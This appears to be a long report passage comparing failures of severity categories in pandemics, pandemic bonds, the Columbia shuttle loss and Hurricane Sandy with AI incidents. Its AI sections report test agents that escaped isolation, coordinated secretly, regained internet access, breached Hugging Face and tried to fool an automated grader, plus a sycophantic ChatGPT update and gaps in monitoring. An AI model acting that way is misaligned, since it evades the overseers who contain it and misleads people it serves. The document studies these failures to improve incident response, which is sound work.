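The designers expected that some outbreaks would not meet the bonds' payout conditions. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) describes a separate "cash window", a reserve of donated money that a committee could spend at its discretion. Congo received tens of millions of dollars through this catch-all clause when the fixed trigger did not pay out.

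COVID-19 easily passed the number of deaths and countries required by the World Bank's pandemic bond, but the terms also required the outbreak to have lasted at least twelve weeks and cases to be growing fast enough in eligible countries. Gulf Times reported that the first decision, 122 days into the outbreak, was not to pay. Insurance Insider ILS's *World Bank confirms pandemic bond remains untriggered by Covid-19 pandemic* reported that the last condition was still unmet on 9 April 2020. The World Bank then announced that the outbreak had met every condition on 31 March.

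On that date, the Bank's poorest members had 4,653 confirmed cases, or 0.62 per cent of the world's total, according to Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*. Those countries did very little testing, so a trigger based on confirmed cases was likely to respond late where people most needed help. The facility paid out $195.84 million, and the last of it reached governments by 30 September (World Bank, 2020), six months after the trigger date and eight months after WHO declared an international emergency. More than 60 countries received an average of about $3 million each.

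The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank’s Early Support to Addressing COVID-19* called the facility's funding "small and not rapid". Looser payout conditions would have cost more, however, since investors already charged higher interest on the bond that was likelier to pay out. Donors covered that interest with money they could have spent on health care. The World Bank closed the facility in April 2021. Its Pandemic Fund, launched in 2022, gives countries grants to prepare for pandemics without waiting for an outbreak to reach a threshold.

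### "In-family" and "out-of-family"

NASA's space shuttle programme sorted problems by whether they were familiar. An "in-family" problem was one that staff had previously experienced, analysed and understood. An "out-of-family" problem was new or fell outside the expected range. The labels measured familiarity rather than danger. A loophole in the definition also let managers approve a fault that exceeded the design limits as in-family if it had happened before.

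The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA changed its view of the foam that insulated the shuttle's external fuel tank. The design rules required the tank to shed no debris, because parts of the shuttle's heat shield were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. But debris hit the shuttle on every flight and left an average of 143 dents. As shuttles kept landing safely, managers came to see the damage as a maintenance job.

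In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off near the struts joining the tank to the shuttle and struck a booster rocket. NASA had classified every earlier known foam loss from that spot as an "in-flight anomaly", which staff had to resolve or prove harmless before the next launch. This time managers assigned only an "action", and its deadline slipped until after the next two flights. They were under pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters had sent employees a screensaver that counted down to that date.

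The argument for continuing to fly was that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights, but that record was weak evidence of safety. If each flight had a 1 per cent chance of a fatal strike, 112 flights would still pass without one about a third of the time. There had also been a near miss in 1988, when debris knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis. The crew may have survived only because the exposed spot lay over a thick aluminium plate.

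Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds later foam hit its left wing. Engineers who found the strike on film the next day had never seen such a large piece hit the shuttle so late in its ascent. The main contractor correctly classified the strike as out-of-family. Under NASA's procedures, the engineers analysing it should then have become a "Tiger Team", with set duties and a direct link to the programme's managers. They became a "Debris Assessment Team" instead, with no manager in charge and little guidance beyond a deadline.

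Over the next few days, the strike's classification shifted. A log entry on 20 January compared the foam with a similar-sized piece lost in October, but did not mention that the October piece had hit a booster and this one a wing. On 22 January, a safety official said he had heard that the strike was in-family. NASA's most senior safety officer left the matter to the shuttle's managers.

The engineers wanted the military to photograph Columbia's wing in orbit. NASA asked the Defense Department to prepare for this but withdrew the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. They knew of none, but she had not asked the team studying the strike. The engineers therefore needed evidence of damage to obtain the photographs that could have provided it. The Columbia Accident Investigation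 Board counted three requests for pictures and eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

Staff also used an existing formula, Crater, to estimate how deeply the debris would penetrate the tiles. Its developers had tested it only on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because the formula usually overestimated damage from small pieces. Like doctors using the SOFA score for COVID-19, they had no test of what the result meant in the new conditions. On 24 January, managers concluded that the damage would need only repairs after landing.

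Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. The foam had made a hole in the heat shield on the front edge of the wing. Spaceflight Now reports that the board gave organisational causes as much weight as this physical one. The board also described a rescue or repair that might have saved the crew if NASA had found the damage early enough.

NASA later redesigned the fuel tank without the block of foam that had come off, and crews began to inspect the heat shield in orbit on every flight. The next shuttle to fly, in July 2005, lost another large piece of foam. The foam missed the spacecraft, but NASA still suspended flights for almost a year, whereas it had not delayed any launches after a similar loss in 2002.

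### A hurricane that stopped being tropical

Before 2013, the US National Weather Service issued hurricane warnings only for tropical cyclones, which draw their energy from warm water, and only if it expected sustained winds of at least 74 miles an hour. As a hurricane moves north, it can become a post-tropical storm, which draws energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. The storm may remain just as dangerous, but under the old rules the National Hurricane Center stopped its bulletins once the storm became post-tropical, and other offices took over with different warnings.

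By 26 October 2012, forecasters expected Hurricane Sandy to reach the northeastern coast with hurricane-force winds but to lose its tropical character at about the same time. If they issued hurricane warnings, they would have to replace them shortly before the storm struck, which could confuse people who were trying to leave. They decided not to use hurricane warnings from Virginia northwards, and local offices there issued warnings of high winds and coastal floods instead.

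Sandy became post-tropical before landfall, as forecasters had feared. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Cyclone Report: Hurricane Sandy* (Blake, Kimberlain and colleagues, 2013), the change came about two and a half hours before the storm reached New Jersey on 29 October with winds of 80 miles an hour. Sandy directly killed 72 people in the United States, 41 of them through the storm surge, in which wind pushes the sea over the land. It caused at least $50 billion in damage.

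The lack of a hurricane warning may have made the danger seem smaller. On 27 October, New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, said that he did not expect a hurricane-like surge and that the city would not order an evacuation. He ordered one for the lowest areas the next day. Nobody knows how many people would have left sooner under a hurricane warning. *The Dynamics of Hurricane Risk Perception* (Meyer, Baker and colleagues, 2014) surveyed coastal residents as Sandy approached and found that they worried about wind when the greater threat was water. A hurricane warning also depends on wind speed, so it might not have corrected that.

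The same label had the opposite effect on insurance. Many policies require homeowners to pay a larger share of the damage from a hurricane. Because Sandy was officially no longer a hurricane, the governors of New York and New Jersey said insurers could not apply those terms, which saved some families thousands of dollars.

Since June 2013, forecasters have been able to issue hurricane warnings, or keep them in place, for a post-tropical storm that poses a significant threat to life and property. Warnings can now reflect the danger even after a storm is no longer tropical, and forecasters judge whether the threat is significant. The Weather Service added separate warnings for storm surges in 2017.

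### How the categories missed

The five cases fit the four types of problem described earlier: missing categories, wrong tiers, harms that add up and misplaced triggers. Some cases fit more than one type.

| Case | Main miss | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 2009 | Misplaced trigger | The phases depended on spread, but the right response also depended on severity |
| Unexplained pneumonia, 2019 | Wrong tier | A suitable category existed, but hospitals did not promptly report cases under it |
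| Pandemic bonds, 2018 to 2020 | Misplaced trigger | Payment depended on deaths abroad and on growth in confirmed cases |
| Columbia, 2003 | Wrong tier | Managers came to treat a new kind of strike as a familiar one |
| Sandy, 2012 | Missing category | Hurricane warnings did not cover a post-tropical storm of hurricane strength |

Only Sandy was a novel failure in that it fell outside the written categories, though forecasters had expected this gap for days. COVID-19 was a new disease, but China had a category that fitted it.

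More precise definitions would have helped with Sandy and perhaps with the bonds. They would have done little for Columbia, where the contractor chose the right label but NASA did not carry out the response it required. An AI company could make the same mistake if its engineers correctly rate an incident as severe but nobody has the authority to withdraw the model. A longer list of symptoms would not have helped in Wuhan, where the obstacle was the interests of the people between the doctors and the national system.

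None of the five cases is mainly about small harms adding up, although the shuttle foam strikes come close. The damage on each flight seemed minor, and managers rarely looked at the damage from all the flights together. The way people choose cases may explain this gap. An official inquiry opens within days of a shuttle disaster, but a harm that grows slowly has no obvious date for starting one.

### What inquiries leave out

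Governments usually open inquiries because something has gone wrong, so inquiry records greatly overstate how often severity categories fail. Suppose a severity scale handles 980 out of 1,000 unusual events well and 20 badly. If officials investigate half of the failures but only one in 100 of the successes, they produce about ten reports on each. Someone who read all the reports would conclude that the scale fails half the time, when it actually fails 2 per cent of the time.

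There are also successes, but fewer people hear about them. China's category for unexplained pneumonia had worked much better in spring 2013, when Xiang and colleagues found that most of the known cases of H7N9 bird flu were detected through it. According to WHO's review, hundreds of health events had come to the organisation's attention since June 2007, but only H1N1 had led to the declaration of an international emergency. Judging WHO's categories by the 2009 pandemic alone would ignore all the events that officials sorted without controversy.

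Even the evidence within an inquiry can be a biased sample. The Columbia board found that five of the seven known losses of foam from the same spot were on Columbia, which had flown only 28 of the 113 missions. If every flight had been equally likely to lose foam, the chance of five or more of the seven being Columbia's would have been about 1 per cent. But Columbia had carried a suitable camera from the start, and NASA had pictures of the spot from 26 of its 28 flights, but from only about half of those by Atlantis and Discovery. Counting only flights with pictures raises the chance to about 5 per cent. The board concluded that the pattern was probably due to the cameras. They explain much of it, though a 5 per cent chance is still fairly low.

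Counting successes would not be enough, since a safe outcome may be due to luck. NASA counted its safe landings and drew the wrong conclusion. A better record would include near misses, such as the tile that Atlantis lost in 1988, and would judge each decision by what people knew when they made it.

Hindsight makes it hard to judge how alarming earlier evidence should have looked. For *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a little-known war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then judge how likely each possible result had been. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those he had told that Britain won gave it 57 per cent. Investigators who know that a shuttle broke up will probably have similar difficulty judging the film of the foam.

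Records made before anyone knew the outcome are the best protection against hindsight bias. The case against NASA's managers is stronger because engineers asked for photographs while Columbia was still in orbit. The case against the pandemic bonds is stronger because Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, published *Pandemic Bonds: Designed to Fail in Ebola* in 2019, before COVID-19 appeared. But in the 2009 pandemic, the evidence on severity remained uncertain well after governments had to order vaccine, so a government that ordered too much may have made a reasonable decision.

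Old emails can mislead too, because investigators tend to look for the warnings that came true. While Columbia was in orbit, a landing-gear specialist at another NASA centre worried that heat would destroy the tyres, and ran simulations of a landing with two of them flat. He had good reason to worry about the foam strike, but the shuttle broke up during re-entry, before it could attempt a landing. A manager at the time would have heard several such concerns and had no way of knowing which to act on.

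To show how common such errors are, and whether people with more discretion would have made fewer, a record must include every time someone applied a category, even when nothing went wrong. The NHS keeps something close to this for Martha's Rule, counting calls that end in advice as well as those that send a patient to intensive care. An AI company could do the same by recording every rating its engineers give, what they knew at the time and what happened next.

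## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and the warnings before it

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a technical report the next month, OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. The report also covers the weeks before the breach, when staff noticed signs of trouble three times, and each time testing continued or soon resumed. The report is OpenAI's own account, written after the event, but it gives dates for much of what people saw and decided.

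### From the first sighting to the breach

The breach happened during cybersecurity tests that measured how well models could attack software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards because the tests can't measure the ability of a model that refuses to attack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

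| Date | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July outage do not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual network activity, and responders trace it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | Heavy agent activity brings down a shared software service, and responders find that it has been compromised | OpenAI opens a security incident, rebuilds the service and resumes testing on 7 July |
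| 8 to 13 July | Agents regain internet access, and break into Hugging Face from 11 July | OpenAI does not notice |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 and 20 July | A new alert leads responders to the agents | OpenAI stops the tests, connects the two incidents and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, about two months after the first sighting.

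### What went wrong at each warning

In August, OpenAI was still developing triggers for unauthorised coordination between agents, so the team that saw the messages in late May probably had no category for them. The notes in the Larkfield agents' shared folder, which fitted no tier, are a simple version of the same problem. But the team also saw forbidden internet access, an ordinary security concern that an existing category should have covered.

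On 27 June, the alarm worked, but staff underrated the severity of what it found. Responders had identified the message board and seen that agents were reaching beyond their own part of the network. OpenAI's report does not explain why the on-call staff still thought the test could continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticised the company's account for lacking self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. Signs of an attack may have looked normal to staff because the test asked models to attack software. Foam strikes had similarly come to look normal at NASA before the loss of Columbia.

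Even if most such alerts were harmless, stopping the test could have been the better choice, for the same reason that a hospital should accept some unnecessary reviews. If missing an escape does 100 times as much harm as interrupting a test unnecessarily, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above about 1 per cent. The responders in June had good reason to think the chance was higher than that.

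The outage a week later got a much stronger response. Responders took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and told the service's developer about the flaw the next day. This was good work by the usual standards of computer security, but a security team mainly asks how an intruder got in and then closes that route. Nobody with authority over the response asked why the models had tried to get in, or whether they would try again. On 8 July, the day after testing resumed, the agents regained internet access by another route. OpenAI had made the same mistake as the Larkfield engineer who corrected the invoice without asking what had changed the figure.

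Nobody considered the warnings together either. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but it was not apparent to the leaders who handled an outage involving the same service eight days later. Whether a rule for grouping incidents would have helped depends on its time limit. The late May sighting came about 32 days before the June alert. That is just outside the 30 days that Gomez and colleagues allow for a shared technical fault, but well inside the 90 days they allow for the same behaviour in different models.

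Problems also built up more slowly during training. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that attempts to probe beyond the permitted tools had become more common as the run went on. In some cases, training had rewarded them. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. A company would have needed to track the messages' severity as well as their number to notice this change.

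From 8 July, the main problem was a misplaced trigger for safeguards. OpenAI already used automated systems to read the models' written reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run these monitors on the tests that led to the breach. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI also believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, but those safeguards applied to customers' use of a model and not to a research model under test. OpenAI had a good reason to turn off refusals during testing, but that reason does not apply to monitoring, which can record an attempted escape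 without hiding what the model can do.

This result is awkward for capability thresholds because a developer needs such tests to find out whether a model has crossed one, and here the tests gave the model its opportunity.

### Did the behaviour lack a category?

OpenAI concluded that agents can behave in new ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". This describes late May well, when agents meant to work alone were unexpectedly helping one another. It is less convincing for June and July. The agents took administrator-level control of a shared service, which anyone would have recognized as serious without a new category if a human contractor had done it.

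By July, the problem was that the event belonged in two categories and OpenAI used only one. The label "security incident" was correct and led to a sensible repair, so nobody had an obvious reason to look for another. Adding a category for misaligned agents would solve this only if responders could put one event in both categories. OpenAI's plan partly addresses the problem by specifying which safety, security and other teams must join the response to a misalignment incident.

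OpenAI's accounts also differ in how they judge the early warnings. Its technical report says that, with hindsight, some of them "could" have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says that they "should" have. "Should" is fair for 27 June and 5 July, because staff had already found misbehaving agents and had reason to worry even without knowing about Hugging Face. It is harder to justify for every odd message in May, since investigators reading old logs know which ones mattered.

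The categories in California's SB 53 fit the incident no better. It would not count as a loss of control because nobody was injured, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The category for deceiving a developer might apply, because agents tried to mislead the software that graded their work. But OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers, and a regulator would also have to decide whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

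Outsiders therefore depended largely on what OpenAI chose to publish, and they learned about the breach before the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported the earlier compromise of OpenAI's test infrastructure on 6 August, about two weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI published its account of the late May sighting on 26 August. A duty to report near misses could have alerted a regulator to the compromise before 11 July, but only if the deadline had been short and OpenAI had recognised the compromise as a near miss.

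### What experts could have foreseen

*OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's announcement by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues that the exact details of the attack were hard to predict but that the models' ability was not surprising. Several independent tests had already shown that leading models could discover unknown flaws in real software and use them to break into realistic systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network, in attacks that the institute estimated would take human experts several working days.

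Epoch AI wrote after the incident, but the test results it cites are from before it, so hindsight could not have affected them. The results are strong evidence that OpenAI should have expected its models to be able to escape a weak test environment. They are weaker evidence of whether the models would do so, which Epoch AI treats as a separate question.

Before July, agents had already tried to get round restrictions when they could not complete a task. Epoch AI mentions a case at the UK institute in which testers accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and it tried to get into the testing system itself. OpenAI's logs contain a similar case from 8 May, when an agent that needed files from the internet tried to get access even though it was not allowed to. Impossible tasks also mattered in July. In the cybersecurity test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model,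 and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Anyone who had compared the earlier cases could have predicted that agents with impossible tasks would look for a way round the rules.

The scale of the cooperation was much harder to predict. Ajeya Cotra took part in an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. She knew at the start that several models had broken into Hugging Face, and she expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately or that belonged to one team. Cotra (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. She had also misjudged their purpose. Most were looking for information that would help them fool the automated grader, rather than for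 answers to their tasks.

Epoch AI writes mainly about ability and Cotra about how the agents organised themselves and why, so they do not contradict each other. The disagreement that matters for a severity scale is about how general its entries should be. Although OpenAI could not have written a tier for 700 agents cooperating to fool a grader, it could have written one for any agent that acts outside the environment it has permission to use. That tier would have covered the events of May, June and July without anyone predicting the details.

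### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI handled a listed danger very differently in August. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on August 7 the company said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model and that it was pausing some work. OpenAI had already begun to require monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or tests. Because of the Astra finding, it extended this requirement to every other use of Astra with tools.

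Further tests removed the doubt. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI released the model two days after confirming the Critical rating, with stronger protections against harmful cyber use, described in its *Safety overview* (2026). It also limited access to the most powerful cyber tools and, as Axios notes, acknowledged that this would block some legitimate work by people defending their own systems.

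OpenAI acted on a possibility with Astra, but in June its staff let the test continue even though they had evidence of actual misbehaviour. A named threshold seems to have made the difference, because people knew from it what an uncertain result meant and what to do about it.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face breach less than three weeks before it restricted Astra, and any company would have been more cautious by then. OpenAI attributes its two-week pause in training to both events. A better comparison may be how OpenAI handled the biology threshold in June 2025, which cannot have been a reaction to the breach because it came more than a year earlier. OpenAI says that as its models approached the High level, it strengthened safeguards, expanded testing, worked with outside experts and added security controls, and that it followed the same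 principle with Astra. Both accounts come only from the company.

OpenAI's framework had listed cyber capabilities since 2023, but this did not protect Hugging Face. The threshold is based on what a model could do for an attacker once it is available, or how dangerous it would be to develop further. It did not help in deciding whether to stop a test in which agents were already misbehaving.

### New triggers and the failures they describe

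OpenAI's August plan adds severity-based triggers for misaligned behaviour (roughly, behaviour that departs from the developer's intentions). Its three examples are trying to get round a boundary, coordinating between agents without authorisation, and circumventing another company's security controls. Each severity level will have its own response. During training, for instance, OpenAI may contain a problem at once, correct it while the run continues or correct it before the next run.

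All three example triggers describe the July incident. They would probably have required someone to escalate the late May sighting, and they should catch a repeat even if the agents use a new technical method. That improves on a ban on one method, which would have failed within a day in July. But the triggers may do little about a failure that involves no boundary, second agent or outside company. For example, a research agent might start writing honest and very persuasive memos to staff, asking for more computing power for itself. Many people would want to know about that, but it would not meet any of the triggers.

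The safety tests for Astra also tend to focus on the last incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on unintended communication between agents and on whether the model declines to attack a decoy when it faces difficult problems from the same cybersecurity test. These tests are sensible because developers should check that a known failure has gone away, but a good score on them is weak evidence about other failures. The card also covers tests by two outside organisations and an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating ordinary work inside the company. These are more likely to find failures that nobody was looking for.

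### Pausing when an alert is unclear

The 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts is more general, because it makes pausing the default. On 27 June, the test would continue unless someone found a reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would have had to show that the alert was false, which they could not have done because the agents were misbehaving. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

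The rule should also be fast enough for an incident like the last one. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If the decision took another 30 minutes, a pause would come about an hour after the activity surfaced. The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted about two days, and OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion began.

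That calculation may overstate how well the monitors work. During the investigation, OpenAI used its findings to make its monitoring better at recognising the kinds of behaviour seen in July. If the current system includes those improvements, July's activity is an easier test than unfamiliar misbehaviour would be. A fairer test would use a type of misbehaviour that the people tuning the monitors had not seen, as in the earlier proposal to remove intrusions from Larkfield's scale and check how staff rate one.

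Staff can also apply the new rule too narrowly. It covers only the most severe alerts, so someone who ranks an unfamiliar event too low can still let it continue. OpenAI says responders are "expected" to pause, which leaves room for exceptions. In a hacking test, responders might dismiss a correct alert as a false alarm because the test is supposed to involve hacking.

The monitors may also fail to flag an unfamiliar event. Their categories, such as deception and sabotage, are broad, but an agent writing persuasive memos might fit none of them. The later stages of the system rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and InfoQ reports that this reasoning became substantially less informative with Astra. The first stage examines the model's internal activity, which may make up for some of the loss. OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires extra computing equal to roughly 20 per cent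 of what the monitored models use, so there will be pressure to exempt work that seems safe. A similar judgement, that the research model was less capable than it proved to be, left the July tests unmonitored.

### Measures that need no list

Some of OpenAI's other changes do not require anyone to recognise a type of failure. The company now isolates risky tests behind several independent barriers because it assumes agents will defeat some of them. It is also developing tools to shut down a whole class of tests at once. Stronger isolation limits what agents can reach, whatever they are trying to do, but it would not stop the persuasive memos, because staff read those willingly.

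OpenAI also plans audits to discover new kinds of misalignment that its existing tests and graders may miss. The audits would partly restore the search for "unknown unknowns" that OpenAI dropped from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. That search was monthly, but the audits have no published schedule, and the plan does not specify who would have to act on a finding.

Safety cases for training, which OpenAI proposed in September, could make unexpected failures easier to act on. A safety case has to state the assumptions the developer is relying on. For the training runs in May, it might have said that agents could not communicate with one another or reach the open internet. The late May sighting would have proved both assumptions false. The argument for continuing the run would then have failed, so the team would not have had to decide how severe the messages were or what kind of incident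 they belonged to. This works for any unlisted failure that breaks a stated assumption, and many will. It does not work if the case is vague or if nobody compares it with what staff are seeing.

People noticed the trouble in late May and again in June, before the agents attacked anyone at Hugging Face. OpenAI's new protocol will cover misbehaviour that employees detect as well as automated alerts, and will specify who can stop a run and who must approve its restart. If the company lets employees report anything that worries them, the protocol could work like the "worried" criterion in hospitals. Whoever receives a report will need to know what other teams have reported and have the authority to stop a test while they find out more.

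## Three AI failures and release decisions that company tiers did not settle

In the 2026 breach, OpenAI's staff had a "security incident" category to use. In three other cases, no tier or threshold settled what to do, so people at the company had to decide. OpenAI released a flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025 although some testers were uneasy. Anthropic withheld a model from general release in April 2026 although its safety policy did not require this. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, and rated the impact minimal.

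### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

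OpenAI ran several kinds of checks before a launch. It used fixed sets of questions to test the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested the most advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and the company looked at their ratings and how they used it. Finally, experts talked to the model to judge whether it felt right, in sessions that staff called "vibe checks".

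None of the tests OpenAI used to decide launches measured sycophancy, although its published description of how its models should behave explicitly discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Sycophancy was therefore a novel failure only in that the launch tests left it out.

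The formal results were good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and nobody had tied their unease to a particular danger. The company gave more weight to the favourable measurements and released the update. A week later, it admitted that this was "the wrong call".

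The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. The update added a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. Thumbs-up ratings were also among the results that the company used to judge A/B tests. People often like an answer because it agrees with them, so flattery would improve a model's results on the test. The experts' impressions did not depend on those ratings, so the experts had separate grounds for doubt, as the child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania did.

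By Sunday 27 April, two days after the update had reached everyone, OpenAI had recognised the problem from user feedback and its own monitoring. That night, the company changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and a bad personality would be grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if the A/B results looked good. It also began to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned early trials for volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

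The new tests guard against a repeat of the same failure, and the rule on impressions could also catch a failure that nobody has listed. But OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object or how strongly, so a manager in launch week can still decide that an objection is too vague. The "worried" criterion in hospitals is easier to enforce because it requires only a review. A similar rule at OpenAI would delay a launch for a few days whenever an expert was uneasy, so that colleagues could try to find out why.

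Outsiders cannot tell how often such unease is justified, because they do not know how many earlier versions also felt slightly off but caused no trouble. Even a complete record would be short, as OpenAI had made only five major updates of this kind in about a year. But waiting a few days to improve a chatbot's personality does little harm.

Passing the tests allowed OpenAI to launch but did not require it to, so the company was free to heed its testers. It chose to trust the quantitative results instead, which also let it launch on time.

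### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

A year later, Anthropic used its discretion to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. Early training results suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. Staff began using it on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied Mythos Preview, describes a sharp rise in cyber abilities. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks with little human help. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had exploited a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably, in a version of the task that left out some of the browser's defences. It was also the first model to complete a simulated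 attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed in a simulation of industrial systems, and the simulated networks lacked many protections that real ones have.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Only selected organisations that maintain important software would get access, and only for cybersecurity work. In a footnote, the company said that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

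The policy's thresholds covered four areas:

- help with making known chemical or biological weapons
- help with making new ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19
- sabotage by a misaligned AI system that people rely on heavily
- AI that greatly speeds up research

None of them covered cyberattacks. An earlier version had listed cyber operations, but without a threshold. Anthropic therefore assessed the model's cyber abilities separately and chose the safeguards for this release itself. It limited access and monitored the partners for uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms, and for uses that are sometimes or often innocent, such as writing attacks or looking for flaws. It did not block any of these, so that defenders could work freely. It planned to block the worst uses and many of the doubtful ones in models with similar abilities that it released to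 everyone.

Anthropic applied the policy and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but it was unwilling to put the model on general sale. A reader who saw only the conclusion about risk would not have guessed this.

This can be seen as discretion filling a gap in the rules. Anthropic's staff noticed a serious danger that had no threshold and took the cautious option, which probably meant giving up sales. This is how the minimum in Amador and colleagues' model is meant to work.

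The rules can also be seen as having failed to govern what was arguably the most consequential release decision an AI company had yet made. If Anthropic had decided to sell Mythos Preview to everyone, the policy's thresholds would not have prevented it. Because the policy had no cyber threshold, it also had no test for when the restriction could safely end. The danger was foreseeable, since OpenAI had been rating its models for cyber risk since 2023.

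These views are compatible. Anthropic may well have chosen correctly, but nobody outside the company could have relied on it to do so. One careful decision is also weak evidence that the next will be careful, since the next might come just after a rival has released a similar model. But a threshold would not necessarily have led to a stricter result, since OpenAI released Astra within days of confirming the model's Critical rating.

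### Judgement inside the written thresholds

Anthropic needed judgement even where it had a threshold. Mythos Preview did so well on many of the most objective tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to tell how close the model was to a threshold. This mattered most for the threshold on automated research, which a model crosses if it can compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic's models had been improving faster than the earlier trend, possibly because AI was already speeding up the research.

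Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the improvement and concluded that human research explained it. It called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive, though it told outside reviewers more. Technical staff surveyed by the company thought, on average, that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that overall progress had still not doubled, partly because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. It decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

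The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons raised a problem like that of the military truck in the park. It applies to a model that can "significantly help" certain groups make such weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview and many other models already met this description if it was read very literally, because they make people more productive in general. Anthropic instead looked for the kind of help a group would get from constant access to a world-leading expert. It found that Mythos Preview did not provide that much help, and said it would probably revise the threshold's wording.

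This interpretation is sensible, because a threshold that many ordinary models cross would not help identify the dangerous ones. It is also the one a company eager to release a model would prefer. In the same document, Anthropic was thus stricter than its policy required on cyberattacks and more lenient than the policy's literal wording on weapons.

### A complaint about a missed deadline

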